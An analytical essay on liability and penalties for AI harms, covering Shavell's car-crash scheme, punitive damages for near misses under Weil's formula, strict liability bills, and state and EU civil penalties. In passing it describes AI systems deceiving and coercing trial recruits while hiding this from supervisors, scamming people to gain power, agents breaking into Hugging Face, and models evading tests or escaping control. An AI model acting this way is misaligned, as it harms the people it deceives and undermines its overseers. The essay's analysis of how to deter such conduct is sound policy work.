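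The argument starts from the cost of lawsuits. Suppose the defendant's payment and the victim's award are both $50,000, 80% of victims sue, and each suit costs the defendant $10,000 in legal fees. An accident then costs the defendant an average of 0.8 × $60,000, or $48,000. If the payment rises to $110,000 and the award falls until only 40% of victims find it worth suing, the average cost is 0.4 × $120,000, which is still $48,000. The defendant takes as much care as before, but there are half as many lawsuits to pay for.

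The same step works from any starting point, so Polinsky and Che conclude that the payment should be as high as the defendant's wealth or considerations of fairness allow. The award should be less than the payment for small losses, to discourage suits that cost more than they achieve, and more than the payment for very large losses, because once the payment has reached its limit, the only way to increase deterrence is to encourage more victims to sue. However, if the award exceeds the payment, two people could invent an accident and share the government's contribution.

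Finding the best amounts requires estimates of how victims respond to awards and how defendants respond to lawsuits. Polinsky and Che reply that choosing a single amount well requires essentially the same information. As a rule of thumb, they suggest giving claimants a fraction of what the defendant pays when losses are small and a multiple of it when losses are large.

Shavell's scheme sets the award at zero. In Polinsky and Che's model, nobody would sue for a zero award, so the defendant would never pay and would take no care. Shavell avoids this result only because the cars report their own crashes. Where the electronic record is unreliable, a small award might help. If A and B each received $2,000 for reporting the crash, A would still bear $48,000 of the $50,000 harm. But each manufacturer would save $25,000 if the crash stayed secret, so it could afford to offer the owners more than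 $2,000 to keep quiet.

### Epstein's defence of the existing rules

The law professor Richard Epstein (2019), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, agrees with Shavell that payments between the two sides weaken the recipient's incentive to take care, but he opposes sending the money to the state. If victims did not sue, officials would be the only enforcers, and everyone would depend on their competence. At present, private lawsuits operate alongside fines and the power to suspend licences, so a failure by officials does not remove all deterrence.

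Epstein would keep strict liability but base it on the rules of the road. If only one car breaks a rule, the side at fault bears its own losses and compensates the other. If both break a rule, the simplest solution is for each to bear half of the total losses. If neither does, each side bears its own losses unless a third party caused the crash. Each self-driving car would carry an identifier naming one party with enough money to pay.

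Suppose B's car runs a red light and hits A's. B's side bears its own $25,000 loss and pays A $25,000, so it already faces the full $50,000. Shavell's criticism of compensation therefore applies only to A, who bears none of the loss and so has no reason to travel less, even though each extra mile brings more encounters with cars like B's.

Epstein says that Shavell greatly exaggerates how often both sides are responsible, and suggests, without citing data, that such cases make up about one percent of accidents. But he means cases in which both sides broke a rule, whereas Shavell's argument applies whenever the mileage and safety of both cars affected the risk. How well Epstein's approach would work for self-driving cars depends on how many of their crashes involve a clear breach. It deals well with a car whose brakes fail at a red light, because that car has broken a rule. If two cars obey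 every rule and collide on ice, however, each owner's incentive is as weak as it would be with no liability.

### Whether efficiency requires uncompensated victims

In *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Wagner considers lawmakers very unlikely to adopt Shavell's scheme, but regards it as a serious challenge to liability theory, because if efficiency requires payment to the state, legal systems have been developing in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. Wagner notes that Finsinger and Pauly proposed a similar "double liability rule" in 1990, and asks whether the economic argument is sound.

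Under Shavell's scheme, passengers can still receive full compensation from their own insurers, as long as they pay premiums that reflect their own risk. The model rules out free compensation, which weakens the incentive to take care.

Compensation can also improve incentives. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, consider accidents that either side could prevent alone. In their example, the injurer can prevent the accident for 20 and the victim can prevent it for 40. If it happens, the injurer must pay 100, but the victim dies and receives nothing. The injurer should take the precaution because the injurer can do so more cheaply. But if the injurer expects the victim to be careful, the injurer will not spend the 20, and a victim who expects this will spend the 40. That outcome is stable, although prevention costs twice as much as it should.

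A victim who lost 100 and received slightly more than 60 would bear a loss of less than 40, and so would no longer take the expensive precaution. The injurer, knowing this, would take the cheap one. D'Antoni and Tabbach direct this criticism at Polinsky and Che, but it also limits Shavell's result, which shows that the ideal outcome is an equilibrium but not that it is the only equilibrium.

### When the injured person is a bystander

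Shavell's example has two owners who each bought a car, but self-driving cars also hit people who didn't buy one. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* mentions a child whom a driverless Waymo taxi hit near a school in Santa Monica. Driverless taxis also differ from the model because the company owns the cars and chooses how safe they are, while passengers pay for rides.

When an accident harms a bystander, strict liability and no liability no longer have the same effect. Suppose a $1,000 upgrade to A's car would prevent 0.05 accidents a year that each do $25,000 of harm to a pedestrian and none to A. The upgrade prevents $1,250 of harm a year, but with no liability A has no financial reason to buy it, even if A fully understands the car's safety. If the manufacturer must compensate the pedestrian, the upgrade saves $1,250 in liability, which A recovers through a lower mileage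 fee. The saving is the same if the manufacturer pays the state instead, so paying the state makes the car no safer than paying the pedestrian does.

Paying damages to the state would still encourage pedestrians to be careful, but Shavell says that courts can largely achieve this by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims. That leaves only the effect on how much people walk. He concludes that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well when injurers and victims are different people. His own scheme would in principle apply to pedestrians too, but a pedestrian who was run over would then owe the state for any damage to the car.

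D'Antoni and Tabbach's criticism is strongest here, and one of their examples is a motorist and a pedestrian at a crossing. If pedestrians receive no damages, they have a strong reason to wait for cars to pass. A manufacturer could take advantage of this by programming its cars to give way less often, even where stopping the car would be the less burdensome precaution.

The insurance assumption is also harder to defend. A's premium can reflect A's choices about mileage and safety, but the child in Santa Monica did not choose the taxi's software or how many taxis would pass the school. If the child's family had to insure against that risk, they would be paying for a danger the company created.

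The assumption that crashes leave an electronic record is the most plausible one, because a car can record hitting a pedestrian as easily as hitting another car. Outside road traffic, a bystander's injury may leave no such record. The victim of a small AI-assisted fraud may be the only person besides the scammer who knows about the loss, and would have little reason to report it if any damages went to the state.

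## Punitive damages for AI near misses

Unlike Shavell's scheme for self-driving cars, punitive damages give victims a reason to report the harm. They usually go to the person who sued, on top of compensation, which can make a claim worth bringing even when the loss is small. They can also make a firm pay for harm to people who never went to court.

Suppose an insurer wrongly rejects 1,000 claims of $10,000 each, and only ten customers sue. The insurer has kept $10 million it owed, and compensating those ten costs it only $100,000. If each of the ten also wins $990,000 in punitive damages, the insurer pays $10 million in total and gains nothing by cheating. However, the ten customers receive 100 times what they lost, and the other 990 get nothing.

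In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003), the law professor Catherine Sharkey argued that the part of a punitive award that reflects harm to absent victims is compensation, which she called "societal damages". In her view, that money should go to the absent victims or to a fund for their benefit, and the plaintiff has no special claim to it.

### Sending part of the award to a fund

Some states already divide punitive awards. Under Iowa's rule, which Polinsky and Che used as an example, the claimant keeps the whole award if the defendant aimed its conduct specifically at them. Otherwise, the claimant gets at most 25% after costs and legal fees, and the rest goes to a state trust fund that pays for legal help for poor people and for insurance assistance. An AI developer rarely sets out to hurt a particular person, so most of a punitive award against one would usually go to the fund.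 Iowa does not use the fund to find the defendant's other victims, so the rule achieves only part of what Sharkey wanted.

In *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court directed part of a punitive award to a cancer research fund without a statute providing for it. A health insurer had stopped paying for chemotherapy for Esther Dardinger, who had brain tumours and later died. A jury awarded her husband $49 million in punitive damages. The court cut this to $30 million, gave him $10 million, and sent what remained after legal fees to the fund, in her name at Ohio State University.

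Sharing the award with the fund gives the claimant and the firm a reason to settle. If an Iowa jury would award $1 million in punitive damages, the claimant can expect at most $250,000 of it. A private settlement that adds $600,000 to her compensation leaves her better off and saves the firm $400,000, but the fund gets nothing.

### The Supreme Court's limits

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), State Farm had refused to settle claims against a Utah driver after a fatal crash, exposing him to a verdict well above his insurance cover. He and his wife sued the insurer and were awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's highest court upheld the punitive award partly because State Farm would be punished for such conduct in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The same reasoning supports setting damages at the harm divided by the probability of payment.

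The US Supreme Court rejected this argument because it had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. It held that Utah could not punish State Farm for lawful acts in other states or for unrelated conduct towards other customers. It also said few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. It left room for exceptions where a very bad act causes little economic loss or is hard to detect. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensation, the ten customers in the earlier example could collect $100,000 each, including their own losses, and the insurer would pay $1 million for $10 million of harm.

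In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), an Oregon smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case, because the company has no chance to defend itself against them, for example by showing that another smoker knew the risks. A jury may still consider harm to others when it judges how badly the company behaved, but it may not add up their losses and charge the company for them, which is what societal damages require.

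The Court has been more willing to count harm that nearly happened. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris* it said that only potential harm to the claimant counts.

### Collecting for a catastrophe before it happens

After an AI catastrophe, it might be impossible to collect damages because the developer is bankrupt, the courts have stopped working, or everyone is dead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed collecting punitive damages earlier, after near misses, in which a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would pay for the uninsurable risk it took as well as for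 the actual injuries. Weil also suggested putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that is supposed to recruit volunteers for a risky drug trial. It can't find enough honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, each of whom loses $100,000. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $2 billion. Dividing this among the 100 victims gives each $20 million in punitive damages, or 200 times their compensation.

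Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one claimant's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or released the model.
- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
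- CT is the total harm that the model could be expected to do in cases where courts can award compensation.
- EP is the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions cut the claimant's type of harm by 1%.
- EA is the average of that figure across all the harms that courts can compensate.

If precautions that halve the claimant's type of harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose N is $10 billion, and half of the compensable harm comes from deception with an EP of 1 and half from careless medical advice with an EP of 0.2. EA is then 0.6. The victims of deception share $10 billion × 0.5 × (1 ÷ 0.6), or about $8.3 billion, and the victims of bad advice share the remaining $1.7 billion. The developer therefore gains most from precautions that also make a catastrophe less likely.

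### An illustrative case

The figures in this example are invented. A model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of harm, so the expected harm, N, is $10 billion. There is also a 50% chance of one related incident, which would do $10 million of harm. All the harm is of one type, so EP ÷ EA is 1. CT is 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million. If the incident happens, its victims would share $10 billion × ($10 million ÷ $5 million), or $20 billion. A 50% chance of paying $20 billion costs the developer $10 billion on average, which equals N.

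| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm (N) | Charge if 0.5 incidents are expected | Charge if 0.05 incidents are expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $200 billion | $2 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |

The charge is proportional to the estimated probability of catastrophe, so an estimate that is ten times too high makes the charge ten times too high. The charge also depends on how many incidents were to be expected, which Weil's explanation obscures. He defines CT as expected harm but then suggests estimating it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. In the illustrative case, that would make CT $10 million and the charge $10 billion, so the developer's expected payment would cover only half of the risk. Similarly, the $2 billion charge in the clinical trial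 example is right only if the developer was certain to have such an incident.

Estimating the number of incidents also creates odd incentives in court. Because a larger CT lowers the award, the developer would gain by arguing that it had expected its model to injure many people, while the victims would have to argue that the developer had expected very few injuries.

### What the law would have to change

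Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says courts are unlikely to drop this requirement because many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to condemn wrongdoing. He notes that Polinsky and Shavell made the economic case for a different rule decades ago and judges did not adopt it. He is therefore more hopeful about legislation, which could also let developers know the rule before the first case arises.

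The requirement may be less of an obstacle when a developer knew it could not control its model. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that a company would risk punitive damages if it defended a release by saying it had no way to reduce the danger.

The constitutional limits are harder to avoid, since a state legislature cannot override them. Weil thinks a statute might meet the Supreme Court's concerns by giving companies fair notice. That would help with *State Farm*, but *Philip Morris* bars punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt is outside it. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, including the claimant, a court that counted only the danger to her would base the damages on one death. A state could try to avoid the problem by collecting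 the money itself as a civil penalty for imposing the risk, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would then apply.

### Catastrophes that come without warning

Weil's proposal works only if developers expect small incidents before a large one. He says such incidents could arise if a system has a narrow aim, such as finishing a drug trial, that being caught afterwards would not affect. They could also arise if a system tries to gain power by scamming people and taking over computers, and is shut down. Incidents that could have gone much worse have happened, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Weil adds that the proposal can work before anyone has paid damages, because a developer that expects to pay for a near miss has a reason to be careful before the first one.

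The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, worried that the scheme would be weakest for the most capable systems, which might show no sign of trouble until they could do enormous harm and get away with it. Weil replied that even if one such system produced no near misses, a very similar one probably would. But he accepted that if developers and their insurers can be confident there will be no warning, developers will take too much risk and other policies will be necessary.

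He sees no strong reason to think this is likely, but there is no strong reason to think it unlikely either, and the table shows how much the charge depends on it. If warnings become ten times rarer, the charge for each must be ten times as large, and if developers expect no warnings, no charge can deter them.

### Developers that prevent only the small incidents

A developer could also teach its model not to lie to drug trial volunteers without making it safer in other ways. The EP term is meant to keep this from saving the developer money, by putting most of the charge on incidents whose prevention also reduces the uninsurable risk. The formula also raises the charge per incident when incidents become rarer. If the developer in the illustrative case halves the expected number of incidents from 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves N unchanged, the charge per incident is $40 billion and the developer still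 expects to pay $10 billion.

Weil recognises one exception, in which a developer pays nothing because it has eliminated the small incidents entirely. In practice, the incentive fails before that point because the developer has limited money. If it can pay at most $100 billion and cuts the expected number of incidents to 0.01, the formula sets the charge at $1 trillion. The developer then expects to pay 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, instead of $10 billion. That is a 90% reduction in its expected payment, with no reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

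A court would also struggle to measure EP, because it would have to know how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of an event that has never happened.

### Whether juries can estimate tiny probabilities

Weil proposes that expert witnesses use tests of the model to estimate N. For each way a catastrophe could happen, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the model is capable of causing it, and another would estimate the probability that the model would cause it if capable. If each probability is 1%, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from all the identified routes gives a minimum for N, because the testers will have missed some. The second set of tests is less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found.

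Weil argues that juries need not be accurate, as long as their errors aren't systematically too high or too low. But people can easily misjudge tiny probabilities by a factor of ten. If half of all juries put a 1-in-10,000 risk at 1 in 1,000 and the other half put it at 1 in 100,000, the errors look balanced. But in the illustrative case, half the awards would be $200 billion and half $2 billion. The average would be $101 billion, about five times the correct charge of $20 billion.

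Weil's better reply is that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that regulators have to make theirs earlier and with less information. By trial, the jury knows how the system failed. However, it can make only limited use of this knowledge, because Weil wants N to reflect what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of release. The failure may show what the developer should have known, but the jury must not raise the probability simply because something went wrong. Regulators can also require a safety test without putting a dollar figure on the risk, whereas a jury has to choose between $2 billion and $200 billion.

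The economist Robin Hanson suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula, under which punitive damages would rise steeply with the number of listed warning signs that applied to the incident. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still need discretion. He also objects that the formula gives every sign the same weight for no good reason. He would accept a fixed formula in a statute if someone found one that tracked the risk closely, but he doesn't think anyone has.

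He also considered taxing developers in advance for the risk they create. He favours such taxes for carbon dioxide, because every tonne does the same damage and the state can count the tonnes. A tax on large AI models would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one if their models were the same size. A charge after a near miss avoids this because it depends on how the model behaved.

### Charges too large to pay

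In the podcast, Weil said that liability insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion, so no ordinary policy would cover the $20 billion charge in the illustrative case. He would require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer could not release a model unless it could afford the policy or raise enough capital to cover the risk. Insurers would also restrain developers who underestimate the danger. Weil admits that this is partly advance regulation. It would give insurers much of the power to decide which models reach the market.

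Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability gives developers poor incentives when the harm could bankrupt them. He imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model could do $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose basic, advanced or comprehensive safety measures. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus expected loss to the developer |
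|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer should choose the comprehensive measures, but under strict liability it chooses the basic ones because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because extra precautions improve the developer's chance of owing nothing. Based on his own figures, negligence seems to help only a little. The developer would spend $50 million on the advanced measures if courts required them, to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive measures, it would save money by ignoring the standard and risking bankruptcy.

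A near-miss charge could do better than either rule. If the developer were sure to have one related incident first, it would owe $2 billion with basic measures and $200 million with comprehensive ones. It could afford either sum, so it would choose the comprehensive measures.

A very large charge could also lead a developer to take more risks. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection" by taking greater risks during the lawsuit in the hope of earning enough to survive. He is describing a developer that has already caused enormous harm. Near-miss damages could put a developer in the same position after an incident that did only $10 million of harm, while it still controlled the models that had nearly caused a catastrophe.

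### Viscusi's doubts about deterrence

Punitive damages may not make companies safer. The economist Kip Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared states that allowed them with Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington, which generally did not. From 1988 to 1992, the four states had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, while the rest of the country had about 13.5. In both groups, 36% of the industrial sites that reported their toxic releases had reduced them. He found no significant deterrent effect after accounting for differences such as income and industry, and recommended abolishing punitive damages for corporate environmental and safety cases.

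Exxon partly funded the research while appealing a $5 billion punitive award for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which is a reason to examine the method closely. The method does have limits. The comparison group is small, with only four states. A company with plants across the country may also set one safety policy for all of them. Punitive damages in Ohio would then make its plants in Michigan safer too, and a comparison between states would miss the effect.

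Viscusi's reason for doubting that punitive damages deter matters more for AI than his accident figures. Punitive damages deter only if a company can predict that riskier conduct will cost it more, and he argues that juries award them too erratically for that. Weil's formula would tie awards to risk, so the old evidence doesn't directly test it. But Viscusi also observed that states reforming punitive damages adopted simple caps and ignored the criteria economists had recommended. Even a $1 billion cap would remove 95% of the charge in the illustrative case.

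### Discouraging developers from looking for risks

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection applies to every kind of liability. A company that investigates its product's dangers creates evidence that victims can use in court, including evidence that it knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators in other industries require safety tests, but with AI the public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks, because they have most of the expertise and information.

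Strict liability removes one reason for developers to stay ignorant, because victims no longer have to show carelessness, but it strengthens another, because evidence that a model caused the harm becomes enough to win the case. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. If criminals use a published copy in a cyberattack, their victims may never be able to prove which model it was. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its records may show who used it. Publishing the weights is the riskier choice, yet it reduces the developer's exposure to liability. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the chance that a court will find the release careless.

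Weil's definition of N partly answers the objection, because it includes what the developer should have known as well as what it did know. A company that skipped an obvious test couldn't use its ignorance to reduce the charge. This works when a court can tell what the test would have found, but it works badly for dangers that only the developer could have discovered, which are the ones that most concern Ramakrishnan.

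He suggests that legislatures add penalties or extra damages when a developer harms someone and either has not taken reasonable steps to find and disclose the incident or has not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After some catastrophes, directors and officers who had failed to hire such experts would have to pay compensation personally. But he doubts that any of these changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, with independent parties checking their work.

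### Strict liability bills

Weil wants strict liability alongside punitive damages and compulsory insurance, and according to Harvard College (2026) he was still presenting the three together in February 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures that adopts only strict liability.

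The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries count if they come from one event or build up over 12 months. The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, though legislatures could change that number. If several such companies contributed to a model, victims could collect their full damages from any one of them, as under CERCLA. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version.

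Smaller firms that adapt a model, and the people who use it, would owe nothing under the act, although other laws would still apply to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends this by arguing that developers use contracts to push liability onto small companies that can't test or fix the model. The bill would make such contracts unenforceable. But it would also make the developer liable when a small firm has deliberately removed the safeguards, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* recommends the opposite.

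The bill contains no punitive damages, insurance requirement or fund, so it would not charge developers for uninsurable risk. A failure that killed 40 people and could easily have killed 40,000 would fall below its threshold, and the victims would have to rely on existing law. At an assumed $10 million per death, 100 deaths would cost $1 billion and 1,000 would cost $10 billion, which is roughly the most that insurance covers. The bill would therefore have its greatest effect on disasters that killed between 100 and 1,000 people, or somewhat more if the developer had substantial assets of its own. A state attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more if the harm was to critical infrastructure.

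Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability of this kind because it ignores the benefits a model brings to people who don't pay for it. A published model that finds software flaws might help a few attackers and many more defenders, and strict liability would charge the developer for the attacks without crediting it for the defence. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies and still make the developer pay for the harm. Weil's proposal is sound in principle, but a state that passed the liability rule without the subsidies could discourage useful releases.

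The two also disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to release a model. Weil says that courts usually ask only whether a company took proper precautions, and that no known precaution makes these systems safe. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treated AI models the same way, victims could sue over a model's release without a new statute, though they would still have to prove that the release was unreasonable.

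The Future of Life Institute has also published a less radical template, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and list factors for deciding whether a model is defective.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would instead reduce developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that the bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. Developers would be protected if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill's thresholds are close to those at which the Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable.

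## Civil penalties for skipped AI precautions: California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Strict liability bills would make a developer pay only after its model had done great harm. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that allow fines against a developer for breaking a rule, even if nobody has been hurt.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which are covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model.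 They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

In California, a large developer owes a penalty if it makes a banned false statement or fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and depends on how serious the violation is (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can sue for it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Safety staff can bring their own suits if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

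New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly the same triggers. Its penalty clause, New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law and adds a requirement for a yearly audit by an independent third party. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor begin in 2028.

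Legislators in California and New York cut the penalties before the laws took effect. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original penalties were $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, divides that cost among them proportionately. If the responsible office cost $10 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 million a year even if it complied with the law. That is twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. A company that operates in either state without filing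 a disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### The EU's percentage of revenue

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

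Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, withholds information or refuses to let officials evaluate a model. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to companies with revenue below €500 million. On Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, the maximum would be about $10.5 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

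| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents |
| Trigger | Missing document or report, false statement, breach of own framework | Same as California | Same as California, or a missing audit | Intentional or negligent breach, or obstructing the Commission |
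| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Private suits under the law | Whistleblowers only | None | None | None for damages |
| Who gets the money | The state, with no fund named | The state, with no fund named | A fund linked to the attorney general | The EU budget |

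The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, sends penalties to the Attorney General Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund. If the attorney general can spend that money on enforcement, each successful case would help pay for the next. The office would then also have a financial incentive to bring weak cases, although a small one because the maximum penalty is $1 million.

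None of the four laws compensates victims. An injured person can still sue under ordinary tort law and might use the company's breach of its own framework as evidence of negligence.

### Which incidents developers must report

The New York and Illinois laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most incidents count only if someone gets hurt. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, for example, qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that California's legislators also narrowed parts of their definition to cases of actual harm.

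The only near miss a developer must report is a model deceiving it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer would have to report a similar incident in New York only if it met this description. Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses would need a wider reporting rule, because courts can't charge for incidents that nobody outside the company knows about.

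### A company's own plan as the standard

The state laws mostly penalise a developer for departing from its own framework. Suppose developer A promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, while developer B promises only to consult outside experts where appropriate. Both release equally dangerous models without outside testing. The state can fine A, but it would struggle to show that B violated its framework.

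Developers therefore have a reason to make few and vague promises. The New York and Illinois laws limit this somewhat. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it secures unreleased weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But neither law sets a minimum safety standard, so A could delete its promise, explain why, and release the next model without the test.

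This approach lets developers choose their own precautions, since they usually know more about the costs and benefits than the state does. Publishing the plans also lets outsiders compare them and criticise a company that promises less than its competitors.

The EU comes closer to naming the precaution. B would have to test its model and reduce the risks even if its own framework didn't require it. Regulators would still have to decide how much testing was enough. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply.

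### The accusation against OpenAI

A dispute in California shows how hard it can be to decide whether a company has followed its own plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project said that this required safeguards against the model deceiving its operators or escaping their control, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

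OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, Fortune reported. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

If courts excused developers whenever their safety frameworks were ambiguous, developers could easily avoid penalties by writing vaguely. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they could treat safety frameworks the same way. That would encourage developers to write clearly, though it could also encourage them to promise less.

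California's attorney general has not publicly pursued the accusation. In late September, his office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its investigation of a different incident, the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). It sued the company in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims for public nuisance and unfair competition, but none for penalties under SB 53.

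There is little other enforcement to judge, because the penalties in New York and Illinois are not yet available and the Commission gained its power to fine general-purpose model developers only in August 2026. To prepare to use its law, New York has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

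### Whether the maximums are high enough

If a developer can save $20 million by skipping a precaution, and regulators catch one such breach in five, the penalty must exceed $20 million ÷ 0.2, or $100 million.

If regulators catch one breach in five, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million gives an expected penalty of $200,000 for a single violation, which is 1% of the $20 million saving. Even if regulators caught every breach, the penalty would be far below the saving. At the one-in-five rate, it can deter a purely profit-driven developer only from skipping precautions that cost less than $200,000.

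One skipped precaution could lead to several violations. A developer might fail to follow its framework, misstate its compliance and publish an incomplete report, which would carry a combined maximum penalty of $3 million in California. The state would have to prove 100 violations for the maximum to reach $100 million.

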